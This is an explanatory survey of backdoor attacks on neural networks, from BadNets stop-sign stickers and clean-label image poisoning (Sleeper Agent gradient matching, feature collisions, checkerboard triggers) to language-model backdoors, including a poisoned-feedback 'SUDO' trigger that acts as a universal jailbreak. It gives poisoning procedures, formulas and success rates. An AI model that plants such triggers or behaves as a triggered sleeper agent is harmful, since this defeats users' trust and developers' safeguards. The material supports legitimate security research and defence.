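# Sleeper agents and backdoor attacks: hidden triggers in image classifiers and language models

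## What a backdoor in a neural network is

A backdoor, or trojan, is behaviour built into a neural network that appears only when the input meets a hidden condition. In the standard example, from *BadNets* (2019, first circulated in 2017), Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg trained a detector to sort photographs of US road signs into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. It was about as accurate as an ordinary detector, but when a yellow square the size of a Post-it note appeared on a stop sign, it reported a speed-limit sign about nine times in ten. A self-driving car that relied on it might drive through the junction without stopping. The yellow square is the trigger, the wrong label is the triggered behaviour, and the person who chose both is the attacker.

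A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. An image classifier takes in pixels and returns a probability for each label, and the label with the highest probability is its answer. A language model takes in text, split into short pieces called tokens, and returns a probability for every token that might come next. Each layer of the network computes intermediate numbers, called activations. Training runs the network on examples with the right answers attached (the labels) and adjusts the weights until the outputs match. The trainer then measures accuracy on a validation set, a group of examples kept out of training. Few people train a network from scratch. Fine-tuning starts with weights that somebody else has trained and adjusts them on a smaller set of examples, so many users run a network whose history they don't know.

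A backdoor would be easy to build if the attacker could add parts to the network. One network would read the sign, another would look for the sticker, and a final layer would change the answer if the sticker was there. Gu and colleagues rule this out because the user normally fixes the network's architecture and would notice an extra piece. The attacker can change only the weights, so the same set of weights has to both read the sign and detect the sticker. Attackers usually achieve this by adding poisoned examples to the training data, in this case stop signs with the sticker on them, labeled "speed limit". The network then learns both rules through ordinary training, because nothing in the procedure distinguishes a rule the owner wants from one the attacker added.

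### One definition, written twice

Gu and colleagues describe the trigger as a function P that takes any input x and returns 1 if x has the attacker's chosen property and 0 if it doesn't. Write F* for the label an honestly trained network gives, F′ for the label the backdoored network gives, and l(x) for the label the attacker wants. The attacker needs two things:

- for every x with P(x) = 1, F′(x) = l(x), where l(x) ≠ F*(x);
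- on the user's validation set, the accuracy of F′ is at least a*, the lowest figure the user will accept.

Without the accuracy condition this would just be a bad network, and the user would send it back.

For language models, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, a Microsoft study on recovering unknown triggers, start from p(y | x), the probability that the model produces output y given input x. A backdoored model follows a conditional policy:

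- p(y | x) = p_t(y | x) if the trigger T is in x;
- p(y | x) = p_b(y | x) if it is not.

Here p_b is the model's baseline behaviour and p_t is the target behaviour, typically a malicious one.

The classifier and language-model definitions are the same. A classifier also outputs a probability distribution, but over three kinds of sign instead of all possible texts. The language-model version becomes the classifier version if we replace "T is in x" with P(x) = 1, let p_t put most of its probability on l(x), and let p_b be whatever passes validation. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) makes this connection explicit with a formula that has two policies and a trigger predicate, T = 1 or T = 0. The predicate covers the user's message, retrieved documents, stored memory and the software around the model.

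Backdoors in language models can have a wider range of triggers and outputs than those in image classifiers. "T is in x" suggests a fixed string, but the condition can be a predicate that tests for any property of the input, including its topic or the year it mentions. A trigger defined by meaning in this way is called a semantic trigger. On the output side, p_t can be a general behavior, such as writing insecure code, whereas a backdoored sign classifier can only output a wrong label.

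Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, gives a small example of a backdoor in a language model. A small model learns to answer questions about capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. Khilar starts a fraction of the training examples with the phrase "Quartz ledger:" and changes their targets so that the model learns to endorse whatever the user suggested. When a user asks for the capital of Peru and suggests Quito, the trained model answers Lima unless the phrase comes first, in which case it answers Quito.

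### Measuring a backdoor, and why validation misses it

Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the triggered behaviour appears. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Which Factors Make Code LLMs More Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks?*, also report a false trigger rate, the share of inputs without the trigger on which the behaviour appears anyway. Clean accuracy is accuracy on inputs without the trigger. An attacker wants a high success rate, very few false triggers, and clean accuracy no worse than that of a model without a backdoor.

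Take ten invented photographs and two classifiers, one honest and one with the sticker backdoor.

| Photo | True sign | Sticker | Honest model | Backdoored model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | stop | no | stop | stop |
| 2 | stop | no | stop | stop |
| 3 | stop | no | stop | stop |
| 4 | speed limit | no | speed limit | speed limit |
| 5 | warning | no | warning | warning |
| 6 | warning | no | stop | stop |
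| 7 | stop | yes | stop | speed limit |
| 8 | stop | yes | stop | speed limit |
| 9 | stop | yes | stop | speed limit |
| 10 | stop | yes | speed limit | speed limit |

A user would typically have photos like 1 to 6 for validation. Both models get five of the six right and make the same mistake on photo 6, so any score computed from these photos is the same for both. Neither model misreads an unstickered sign as a speed limit, so the false trigger rate is zero. Testing six thousand more photos without stickers may not reveal a difference either, because the definition allows the backdoored model to match the honest one wherever P(x) = 0. The models differ only on photos 7, 8 and 9, and the user would have to guess the sticker to include photos like those.

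A text trigger is practically impossible to find by blind guessing. Khilar's phrase is four tokens long and the model's vocabulary has 49,152 tokens, so there are roughly 6 × 10¹⁸ possible four-token sequences.

The backdoored model scores four out of four on the stickered signs, but the clean model also misreads the one in photo 10, perhaps because the sticker covers a letter, so the backdoor may not have caused that error. Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks*, argue that counting such errors as successes has inflated published results. For language classifiers with triggers made of writing style or sentence structure, they found that the backdoor was not the main source of the high success rates. They propose subtracting the clean model's rate, which here lowers the score from 100 per cent to 75. This correction should matter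 most when there are few possible labels. It should matter less for the code-summarising models that Wang and colleagues backdoor to emit a fixed sentence, because a clean model would almost never write that sentence by accident.

Researchers set the thresholds for a successful backdoor by convention. *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026) counts a language model as successfully backdoored if the programmed response appears on at least 90 per cent of prompts with the trigger tag and at most 0.5 per cent of prompts with a harmless tag. Those thresholds are sensible for a laboratory, but a public model that misfired on 0.5 per cent of a million clean prompts a day would do so 5,000 times daily, and someone would probably notice.

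### Where the attacker stands

An attacker's options depend on what the victim gets from them. *Backdoor Learning* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), a survey of the field, distinguishes between victims who use the attacker's dataset, training service or finished model.

An attacker who only supplies data can alter examples but doesn't choose the architecture or run the training, and often can't be sure that anyone will use the poisoned data. Wang and colleagues consider an attacker who plants altered code in public repositories and has to hope that dataset builders collect it, so the poisoned share is probably very low. The US standards agency NIST (2025) describes how some publishers release a training set as a list of web addresses, and an attacker may be able to buy some of the listed domains and replace their content. In these attacks, the defender still controls the data, the training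 and the model.

A trainer receives the user's data and architecture and returns trained weights. During training, the trainer can poison the data, change settings such as the learning rate, or set some of the weights by hand. The user can test and fine-tune the returned model but cannot see how the trainer produced it.

A distributor offers a finished model and controls everything up to the moment of use. A user who downloads the weights has white-box access and can inspect and modify them, while a user who rents the model through an online interface has black-box access and sees only inputs and outputs. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that large models are expensive to train, so people share and reuse them, and one compromised model in a public repository can reach many downstream users. They also allow for a case with no attacker, in which a well-meaning developer includes poisoned data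 by mistake.

An attack that works for a data supplier also works for a trainer or a distributor, as Li and colleagues note. The defender has the most options against a data supplier and the fewest against a distributor.

NIST, writing about classifiers and other predictive systems, holds that backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that need control of both training data and test data. This is right for the stop sign, where somebody has to put up the sticker. It fits language models less well, because some triggers can appear in ordinary use without the attacker doing anything after training. *ConfGuard* (2025) distinguishes triggers that the attacker types from common words that ordinary users type without knowing their effect. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) gives the example of the current year in a system prompt, the standing instructions that a model's deployer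 puts before the conversation.

### What a backdoor is not

Backdoors are most closely related to adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, so that an honestly trained network gets them wrong. Evtimov and colleagues, whom Gu and colleagues cite, worked out sticker patterns that would make an honestly trained network misread stop signs. Gu and colleagues chose their sticker first and then trained a network to react to it. An adversarial attacker has to study a model, typically by querying it many times. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020) adds that this attacker usually crafts a new perturbation for each input, whereas a single backdoor trigger can work on any input.

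Universal adversarial perturbations are an exception, because each is a single pattern that fools a network with no backdoor on a wide range of images. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the two attacks then seem to be the same. The remaining difference is that somebody put the backdoor into the network.

From the outside, a planted backdoor can be hard to distinguish from an accidental flaw. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme on detecting trojans, describes "natural trojans" that nobody planted. A model picks these up from accidental regularities in its data, such as cows that always stand on grass, and an attacker may be able to exploit them much like planted triggers. The formal definition of a backdoor excludes them because it compares the suspect network with an honestly trained one,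 which an inspector seldom has.

Poisoning is a wider category than backdoors. Its cruder form, availability poisoning, makes a model worse and can be detected with a validation set. Gu and colleagues discuss an attack on collaborative training that poisoned 10 per cent of the data and caused one class to be misclassified 99 per cent of the time. They expect that any user who ran a validation set would have noticed. Targeted poisoning is harder to notice because it makes a model fail on a particular image chosen in advance, without a trigger. However, Souri, Fowl and colleagues (2021) observe in *Sleeper Agent* that such attacks often fail on more than one target image. A backdoor can also be created without poisoned data. Li and colleagues list attacks that edit the weights directly or add a malicious module to the network.

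A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model past the restrictions its developer placed on it. *Patcher* (2026) distinguishes jailbreaks, which leave the model's parameters unchanged, from backdoors, which alter them. A backdoor can still have the same effect as a jailbreak. NIST describes backdoors whose trigger word acts as a universal jailbreak, making a model that normally refuses harmful requests comply whenever the word is present. The same word should have no special effect on a clean copy of the model. Matsuoka raises a harder case, a dormant instruction in an AI agent's stored memory or in a plug-in. It fits the conditional formula, but the weights are clean, and Matsuoka reserves the term "model-weight backdoor" for conditions learned into the network itself.

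### Two things called "sleeper agent"

The name "Sleeper Agent" has two uses. Souri and colleagues used it in 2021 for a method of attacking image classifiers. It is a clean-label attack, meaning every altered training image keeps its correct label. It is also a hidden-trigger attack, because none of those images contains the patch that later sets off the backdoor. The changes to the images are too faint to see. The method worked on networks trained from scratch, where earlier hidden-trigger attacks had failed.

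In 2024, "Sleeper Agents" by Hubinger and colleagues applied the name to language models themselves. Bullwinkel and colleagues follow that study in defining a sleeper agent as a model that has learned to associate a trigger with a particular output or range of outputs, which is the conditional policy given above. This definition doesn't require the poisoning to be subtle. The sleeper agents in *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* were made by duplicating 500 training instructions, adding a visible trigger tag to the copies, and using a repeated hateful sentence as the answer. This poisoning is very crude compared with the 2021 attack.

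A conditional policy needs only a condition and two ways of responding. Matsuoka states explicitly that the switch can work without intent or loyalty in the model. The spy metaphor also suggests a model with a hidden aim of its own that behaves well until its chance comes, which is a separate hypothesis called deceptive alignment.

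## Planting triggers in image classifiers

The first image backdoors involved no hidden aims, only altered training data. Gu and colleagues worked out the method on handwritten digits before they tried it on road signs. They used MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images of the digits 0 to 9, and a small network that reads 99.5 per cent of them correctly. The procedure has four steps:

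1. Pick a random share of the training images and copy them.
2. Add the trigger to every copy. Gu and colleagues tried a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner, and a small pattern of bright pixels in the same place.
3. Change the label on every copy to the one the attacker wants.
4. Add the copies to the original images and train on everything.

The original images stay in the training set with their correct labels. If a plain 7 is labeled 7 and the same 7 with a bright pixel is labeled 8, the network can fit both only by using the pixel. Gu and colleagues first checked that the corner where they placed the pixel is always dark in ordinary MNIST images, so that no clean digit would trigger the backdoor by accident. In some runs, they also had to change the learning rate or the number of images per training step before training would converge.

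In the simpler version of the attack, the pixel makes the network classify one digit as another, such as a 1 as a 5. Gu and colleagues tested all 90 combinations. Error on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than for a network without the backdoor, and sometimes slightly lower. On triggered images, the network missed the attacker's label at most 0.09 per cent of the time. In the all-to-all version, the pixel makes the network classify every digit as the next one up, so the network must still recognise the original digit to output the attacker's label. The average error was 0.56 per cent on triggered images and 0.48 per cent on clean ones, compared with 0.50 per cent for the network without the backdoor.

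Adding more copies made the trigger more reliable but raised the error on clean images. Gu and colleagues found that 10 per cent of the training set was enough, and since their attacker ran the training, they had little reason to use less. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) repeated the attack on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small colour photographs of animals and vehicles in ten classes, and needed to alter only about 75 of them, or 0.15 per cent.

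Road signs are a harder case than digits because they appear at many sizes and angles. Gu and colleagues used a US dataset of 8,612 images in which a box marks the position of each sign. They used the boxes to scale a picture of a sticker to the sign and paste it on, though they couldn't match the angle. Besides the yellow square, they tried pictures of a bomb and a flower. The three backdoored detectors classified 90.3, 94.2 and 93.7 per cent of the stop signs with stickers as speed-limit signs.

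The three backdoored detectors averaged 89.3, 87.1 and 90.2 per cent accuracy on clean signs, against 90.0 per cent for the detector without a backdoor. Gu and colleagues conclude that all three would pass validation. But the detector trained to respond to the bomb trigger was only 76.3 per cent accurate on clean speed-limit signs, down from 88.3 per cent, and a user who checked each class separately might have rejected it.

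All of these stickers existed only in software, so Gu and colleagues tested a real one by putting a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographing it. The detector classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95 per cent confidence. A single photograph is weak evidence of how well the attack would work at different distances and in different weather, but it showed that a physical sticker can activate a backdoor trained with digital ones. They also found neurons that respond only to the sticker, and the backdoor still caused errors after they retrained the network on Swedish signs.

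### Blended triggers and trojaned models

*Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) assumes a much weaker attacker, who knows neither the model nor the training data and can only slip in a few examples, as a dishonest member of a data-collection team might. The attacker wants a face-recognition system to mistake other people for someone with access to the building. Chen and colleagues used about 600,000 images of 1,283 people.

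To make the trigger hard to see, they mixed it into the whole photograph:

Π_α(k, x) = α·k + (1 − α)·x

Here x is an ordinary photograph, k is the trigger pattern (a cartoon cat, or random noise), and α is the share of the pattern in the mixture. The attacker can use a small α for the poisoned examples, which somebody might inspect, and a larger α later to set off the backdoor. The attack succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time with 115 poisoned examples.

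Chen and colleagues also tried glasses as a trigger because, unlike a blended cartoon image, they can be worn in front of a camera. They pasted sunglasses onto 57 photographs, labelled them all as the target person, and got success rates above 90 per cent. This also worked when the glasses were faint in the training photographs (α = 0.2) and solid only at test time. The 57 photographs are about 0.01 per cent of the data, but they could easily be a tenth of those with the target's label, since the average person in this dataset has fewer than 500 photographs.

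A distributor can plant a trigger without any of the original training data. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks*, started from a published face-recognition network and assumed they had no access to its training photographs. They first chose a shape for the trigger, such as the Apple logo, and a neuron in a middle layer whose activation depends strongly on that part of the image. They then adjusted the colours inside the shape to make the activation as high as they could, raising it from 0.1 to 10 in their illustration.

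Liu and colleagues next generated training data. They took an average face from an unrelated public dataset and changed its pixels until the network classified it as a particular person with high confidence, then did the same for every other person the network could recognize. Most of the resulting images look nothing like the person, but they work for training. Finally, they retrained the later layers on two versions of each face, one unaltered with its own label and one stamped with the trigger and labelled as the target.

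The attack takes minutes to hours. Liu and colleagues applied it to five networks, which were built for face recognition, speech recognition, age estimation, judging the attitude of a sentence, and driving. The attack added 2.35 per cent to the test error on average, and the trigger worked on 96.58 per cent of inputs from the original data that were stamped with it. But the attacker has less choice of trigger. An arbitrary logo hardly worked, because it has little effect on most neurons, and amplifying that effect means changing so many weights that normal behaviour suffers.

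### What somebody looking at the data would see

In Liu and colleagues' attack, only the attacker sees the altered images, and the same can be true when a malicious trainer poisons the data. An attacker who supplies data to someone else risks detection, because the victim can inspect it. For example, a photograph of a truck labeled "bird" with a black-and-white square in the corner has both a wrong label and a visible trigger.

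Turner and colleagues showed that a defender can find poisoned images without looking through all 50,000 in a training set. They trained a classifier on 1,024 images known to be clean and ran it on a CIFAR-10 training set that contained 100 poisoned images. They then sorted the images by loss, a number that is high when the classifier gives the stated label a low probability. About 20 of the roughly 300 images with the highest loss were poisoned, and these were plainly mislabelled. The other 80 or so remained undiscovered, but a defender who finds 20 trucks labelled as birds, all with the same square in the corner, knows what to search for. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), a survey, still describes mislabelled poison as often the easiest kind to filter out.

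### Correct labels

An attacker can keep every label correct by putting the trigger only on images that already belong to the target class. Turner and colleagues tried this, and it didn't work. Even with the trigger on a quarter of a class's images, the attack passed 50 per cent success for only one of the ten classes. A network can learn to recognise a bird without the trigger square in the corner, so training does little to connect the square with the label.

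Their solution was to make the bird harder to recognise, but only for the network. One method uses a generative model, which can produce images part of the way between two others, to move the bird slightly towards another class. The other, which worked better, borrows from adversarial examples. The attacker takes a separately trained classifier with weights θ and replaces the image x with

x_adv = the image x′ that maximises L(x′, y, θ), subject to ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

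where y is the correct label, L is the loss, and ε limits how far the image may move. Turner and colleagues set ε to 300 in ordinary Euclidean distance. Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, that is about 5 brightness levels out of 255 for each colour value, and every image they inspected still matched its label. They then added the trigger. With 75 such images, the attack succeeded more than half the time for half of the classes.

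If the network relies on the trigger because the bird is hard to recognize, it should fail on the same training images once the trigger is removed. Turner and colleagues checked this and found that loss on the poisoned images was low throughout training with the trigger in place and stayed high without it. They also found that a little random noise in place of the perturbation helped the attack, while a lot of noise hurt it. They guess that a network trained on images with no visible bird learns to use the trigger only when the image has no other useful features, so the attack fails on a clear photograph of a truck.

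Every poisoned image still had the square in its corner. Turner and colleagues faded the square, so that it shifted each colour value by only 16 levels, and copied it to all four corners, because training pipelines often flip and crop images at random. The faded version needed about 300 poisoned images (6 per cent of the target class, 0.6 per cent of the whole set), although in many cases an attacker could bring the success rate close to 100 per cent by showing the trigger at full strength after training. *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) reports that clean-label attacks generally need more poisoning and succeed less often than attacks that change the labels.

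### Keeping the trigger out of the data

Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2019), in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, removed the trigger from the training images. Their attack targets a victim who downloads a network trained on ImageNet, a very large collection of labelled photographs, and fine-tunes its last layer to tell two new classes apart. The earlier layers, which stay frozen, turn an image into a list of activations called its features, and the last layer receives only these features.

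This gives the attacker an opening, because two images can look entirely different and have nearly the same features. Take a source class (say, dogs) whose images the attacker wants the network to misread, and a target class (cats). Let t be a photograph of a cat, s̃ a photograph of a dog with the trigger patch pasted on, and f the frozen layers. The attacker looks for a poisoned image z that minimises

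‖f(z) − f(s̃)‖², subject to ‖z − t‖∞ < ε

The constraint keeps every colour value in z within ε of the cat photograph's, and Saha and colleagues set ε to 16 out of 255. A person therefore sees a correctly labelled cat. But z's features at the network's last layer are almost the same as those of a dog with a patch, so a network that learns to call z a cat also learns to call the patched dog a cat. This is called a feature collision. *Poison Frogs!*, which Reese and colleagues credit with introducing clean-label poisoning for images, inspired Saha and colleagues, but its attack made the network fail only on particular images. To make a trigger that works on new dogs, and with the patch anywhere in the picture, Saha and colleagues optimised a whole batch of poisoned images together, changing the dogs and the position of the patch throughout.

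Adding 100 poisoned images to 800 clean ones of the target class cut accuracy on patched source images to 43.7 per cent, against 98.7 per cent for a clean model. Accuracy on images without the patch was still 98.2 per cent. When Saha and colleagues used the BadNets method on the same task, with wrong labels and a visible patch, accuracy on patched images fell to 42.4 per cent, so hiding the trigger barely weakened the attack. But these classifiers chose between only two classes, so random guessing would score 50 per cent. In a harder test with 1,000 classes and 400 poisoned images, the attack succeeded 36 per cent of the time.

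The attack's main limitation is its dependence on the feature extractor f. The attacker has to know which network the victim will download, and the victim has to leave its early layers unchanged. When Saha and colleagues built their poison from the features of an earlier layer and let the victim retrain three layers instead of one, accuracy on patched images recovered from 50 to 65 per cent. In a network trained from scratch, no layer is frozen, so training soon changes the features that the poisoned image z and the patched image s̃ shared at the start, and the two no longer collide.

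### Sleeper Agent and gradient matching

Souri and colleagues wanted a hidden trigger that would work on a network trained from scratch, by a victim whose architecture and settings the attacker doesn't know. They state the attacker's task as two optimisation problems, one inside the other:

- outer problem: choose δ to minimise the average of L(F(x + p; θ(δ)), y_t) over images x from the source class;
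- inner problem: θ(δ) is the set of weights that minimises the sum of L(F(x_i + δ_i; θ), y_i) over the whole training set.

The pairs (x_i, y_i) are the training images and their correct labels, and δ_i is the change the attacker makes to image i. At most M of these changes can be nonzero, and none may shift a colour value by more than a fixed amount, usually 16 out of 255. F is a surrogate network that the attacker trains as a stand-in for the victim's. The patch is p, and the label the attacker wants is y_t. The inner problem is the victim's training run, and the outer problem is to find changes that make the trained network classify patched dogs as cats. The patch p appears only in the outer problem, so the victim never trains on it.

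Solving this exactly would mean working out how every small change to a pixel affects the final weights after an entire training run, which is not feasible for a deep network. Souri and colleagues replaced it with a condition on single training steps. The gradient of a loss, written ∇, lists how the loss changes as each weight changes, and training moves the weights a little way against it. There are two gradients to compare:

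- ∇L_train comes from the M altered images with their correct labels. It determines how these images will push the weights when the victim trains on them.
- ∇L_adv comes from patched source images with the label y_t. It determines how the weights would move if the attacker could train on patched dogs labelled "cat" directly.

The attacker then adjusts the changes δ to minimise

A = 1 − (∇L_train · ∇L_adv) / (‖∇L_train‖ ‖∇L_adv‖)

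The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. A is 0 when they point the same way, 1 when they are at right angles, and 2 when they point in opposite directions.

Suppose the network has only two weights and ∇L_adv is (3, 4). An ordinary cat photograph might have the gradient (4, −3). The dot product is 12 − 12 = 0, so A is 1, and training on this photograph does not help the attacker. Now suppose a faint change to the pixels, which adds no dog or patch, turns the gradient into (4, 3). The dot product is then 24, both gradients have length 5, and A drops to 1 − 24/25 = 0.04. A training step of size 0.01 on the altered photograph lowers the attacker's loss by roughly 0.24.

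A network can learn a trigger that never appears in its training data because an image influences training only through the gradient it produces, and many different images can produce similar gradients. A person who checks the pixels and labels finds nothing wrong with either.

The gradients match only at the weights for which the attacker computed them, and the victim's weights change throughout training. Souri and colleagues therefore paused several times while making the poison to retrain the surrogate on the data poisoned so far, then continued from the new weights. They also chose to alter the images with the largest gradients, which influence training most. On CIFAR-10, gradient matching alone succeeded 34 per cent of the time. Adding only retraining raised this to 59 per cent, adding only the choice of images raised it to 63 per cent, and adding both raised it to 85 per cent.

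| Test | Images altered | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, surrogate and victim of the same architecture | 50 (0.1%) | 25% |
| same | 100 (0.2%) | 50% |
| same | 250 (0.5%) | 72% |
| same | 500 (1%) | 85% |
| CIFAR-10, poison made on one architecture and used against two others | 500 (1%) | 30% |
| CIFAR-10, poison made on a mixture of architectures without the victim's | 500 (1%) | 54% |
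| ImageNet, same architecture | 250 (0.025%) | 27% |
| same | 500 (0.05%) | 44% |

Accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images barely changed, from 92.3 to 92.2 per cent. On ImageNet it fell by about two percentage points, which a careful user might notice. The 44 per cent success rate on ImageNet is far above the 0.1 per cent expected from random guessing among 1,000 classes, though lower than the 90 per cent of BadNets.

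The fall to 30 per cent probably matters most in practice, since an attacker who plants images on the web can't know which model someone will train on them. Making the poison using several architectures together recovers part of the loss. Results varied widely with the pair of classes. In most of the CIFAR-10 trials with full retraining, the success rate was above 95 per cent, so the average of 85 per cent must include some trials with much lower rates. To explain the variation, Souri and colleagues point to classes where the object fills the frame and dominates the image even with a patch on it. They also tried several defences, and the ones that weakened the attack most also greatly reduced the model's accuracy.

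Souri and colleagues tested the two older clean-label attacks under the same conditions as Sleeper Agent, with 1 per cent of CIFAR-10 altered and a victim who trains from scratch. Saha and colleagues' method succeeded 4.1 per cent of the time and Turner and colleagues' 3.7 per cent, against 80 per cent for Sleeper Agent. Neither older method was designed for these conditions. Saha and colleagues had assumed a frozen network, and Turner and colleagues had not limited the change to each colour value, so Souri and colleagues had to make the latter's perturbations fainter to meet the limit. Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, had already found that poisoning results depend heavily on the details of the test and may not carry over to realistic settings.

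### What later work changed

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Checkerboard*, then outperformed Sleeper Agent in turn. They allowed each attack to alter only 20 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 images, with changes of at most 10 levels out of 255. Sleeper Agent's success rate fell to 0.7 per cent, while their own attack reached 95.7 per cent, and 74 per cent with a single altered image.

Yang and colleagues looked for the faint pattern that would stand out most against the natural variation in photographs. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to be similar, so they searched for the pattern with the largest differences between neighbours. The result was a checkerboard that slightly lightens every other pixel and slightly darkens the rest. The attacker adds it to a few images of the target class, whose labels stay correct. This method is much simpler than the optimised attacks because it doesn't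 require training a surrogate model. Making the poison takes less than a tenth of a second, while most of the optimised attacks took between a thousand and a hundred thousand seconds.

*Narcissus* (2022) had already made clean-label attacks easier. It alters 0.05 per cent of the training set and needs only examples of the target class, whereas earlier attacks relied on knowing the whole training set. Under Yang and colleagues' tighter limits on CIFAR-10, however, it succeeded only 0.5 per cent of the time. It is no longer generally true that correct labels require more poison, at least for small images and convolutional networks, the standard design for images when this research began. But on a set of 100 ImageNet classes, the checkerboard attack needed 520 poisoned images, 40 per cent of the target class, to reach 84 per cent success. With 20 poisoned CIFAR-10 images, it succeeded only 36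 per cent of the time against a small vision transformer, a newer type of network.

Sleeper Agent still has two advantages over the checkerboard. Its trigger is a patch, so an attacker could print it and stick it on an object, whereas a pattern that alternates at every pixel has to be added to the image file. Sleeper Agent's trigger is also absent from the training data, while the checkerboard is present, however faint. *Backdoor Attacks under Lossy Compression* (2026) describes a further problem for faint triggers. Compression formats such as JPEG save space by discarding fine detail, and most clean-label triggers consist of fine detail. A one-pixel checkerboard is the finest detail an image can contain, so it should be especially vulnerable to compression.

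Other researchers kept the wrong labels and tried to make the trigger invisible. *Backdoor Attacks under Lossy Compression* lists triggers that warp the image slightly, hide a string of text in its pixels, reduce the number of colours, or alter its frequencies. A semantic trigger needs no change to the image. In an attack that Reese and colleagues describe, the trigger is something already in the photograph, such as a red car, and the attacker changes only the labels of a few photographs that contain it. This leaves no odd pattern to find, although the labels are still wrong.

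Triggers can now also cause a wider range of wrong labels. A BadNets sticker usually led to one wrong label, but later universal attacks let the attacker steer inputs to any class the network can output. The first of these attacks used visible triggers, while *IU* (2026) uses hidden ones.

Reese and colleagues also describe attacks on other parts of the pipeline. BadEncoder, for example, puts the backdoor into an image encoder, a general-purpose network that turns pictures into features. Many developers build on the same encoder, so one compromised encoder can affect many classifiers. Other attackers hide the backdoor in components of the architecture, such as activation functions. Gu and colleagues had left the architecture for the user to specify.

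Hidden-trigger attacks on language-processing models predate Sleeper Agent. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) describes one in which the poisoned sentences share no words with the trigger phrase, so a defender can't find them by searching the training data for the phrase.

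## Conditional behaviour in language models

The first backdoor attacks on text used a word or sentence as the trigger, where BadNets had used a pattern of pixels. Qi, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Hidden Killer*, credit Dai and colleagues (2019) with the first study devoted to text. Dai and colleagues inserted one fixed sentence, such as "I watched this 3D movie", at random places in film reviews as the trigger for a classifier that sorts reviews into positive and negative. Later attacks changed the trigger and then the response, until neither looked much like its counterpart in an image classifier.

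### Rare words, sentence structure and human feedback

Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, considered an attacker who publishes a pre-trained language model. A victim then downloads it and fine-tunes all its weights, for example to judge reviews or filter spam. The triggers were nonsense words such as "cf" and "bb". Adding "cf" to one scathing film review raised the model's confidence that the review was positive from 0.10 to 100 per cent. Rare words suit the attacker because ordinary users seldom type them. The victim's data also seldom contain them, so fine-tuning hardly changes their effect on the model.

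The attacker needs weights that still contain the backdoor after the victim's fine-tuning, which is again one optimisation problem inside another. Kurita and colleagues simplified it with a condition on gradients, as Souri and colleagues later did for images. They minimised

L_P(θ) + λ · max(0, −∇L_P(θ) · ∇L_FT(θ))

Here L_P is low when reviews with the trigger get the attacker's label, L_FT is the loss the victim will minimise, and λ sets the size of the penalty. If the gradients of L_P and L_FT are (3, 4) and (4, 3), their dot product is 24, so a step of fine-tuning also strengthens the backdoor and the penalty is zero. If they are (3, 4) and (−4, −3), the dot product is −24, so fine-tuning would damage the backdoor and the penalty is 24λ. In a variant of the attack, Kurita and colleagues also replaced the trigger's embedding (the list of numbers that represents a word inside the network)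 with the average embedding of ten words typical of the target label.

When the attacker knew the victim's data, ordinary poisoning flipped every triggered review, and the penalty mainly helped to preserve accuracy on clean reviews. The penalty mattered more when the attacker had only IMDb film reviews as a substitute. Ordinary poisoning then flipped 14.5 per cent of the triggered reviews, compared with 99.8 per cent with the penalty. The IMDb result may be unusual, however, because ordinary poisoning still flipped every triggered review when the substitute was Yelp or Amazon reviews.

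A trigger word like "cf" is easy to filter out. The ONION defence deletes any word whose removal makes a sentence much more predictable to a language model. Qi and colleagues avoided this defence by using sentence structure as the trigger. They picked a pattern that is rare in the training data, a subordinate clause followed by a comma and the main clause, and used a paraphrasing model to rewrite sentences to fit it. For example, "There is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" became "When you see a child suffer, there is no pleasure."

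On film reviews, this trigger worked 98.2 per cent of the time against BERT, a widely used language network, and 98.0 per cent with the ONION defence in place. ONION cut the success rate of inserted rare words from 100 per cent to 40.3 per cent. Qi and colleagues also mixed 40 poisoned sentences with 160 normal ones and asked people to identify the machine-altered ones. Their F1 score, where 100 means perfect detection, was 72.5 for inserted words and 9.9 for altered structure.

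The attack needed poison in 20 to 30 per cent of the training data, far more than most image attacks. Its success rate may also overstate the backdoor's effect, since Shen and colleagues objected that clean models make many of the same errors when triggers are made of structure or style. Some of the paraphrases lose their meaning. One complaint about a badly made crime film ends "it was for a slummy Hollywood caper flick", which a clean model could easily misjudge. The same objection applies to an attack described in *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (2025), which rewrites text in the style of the Bible or of poetry and succeeds more than 90 per cent of the time.

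In all these attacks, the response to the trigger is a wrong label. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, planted a trigger that changes how a chatbot treats harmful requests in general. They attacked reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to make chatbots helpful and harmless. People compare pairs of answers, a second network called the reward model learns to predict their choices, and the chatbot is then trained to score highly with the reward model. The attacker, who is one of the people comparing answers, adds a secret word ("SUDO" in most of the experiments) to harmful requests and marks the more harmful answer as better.

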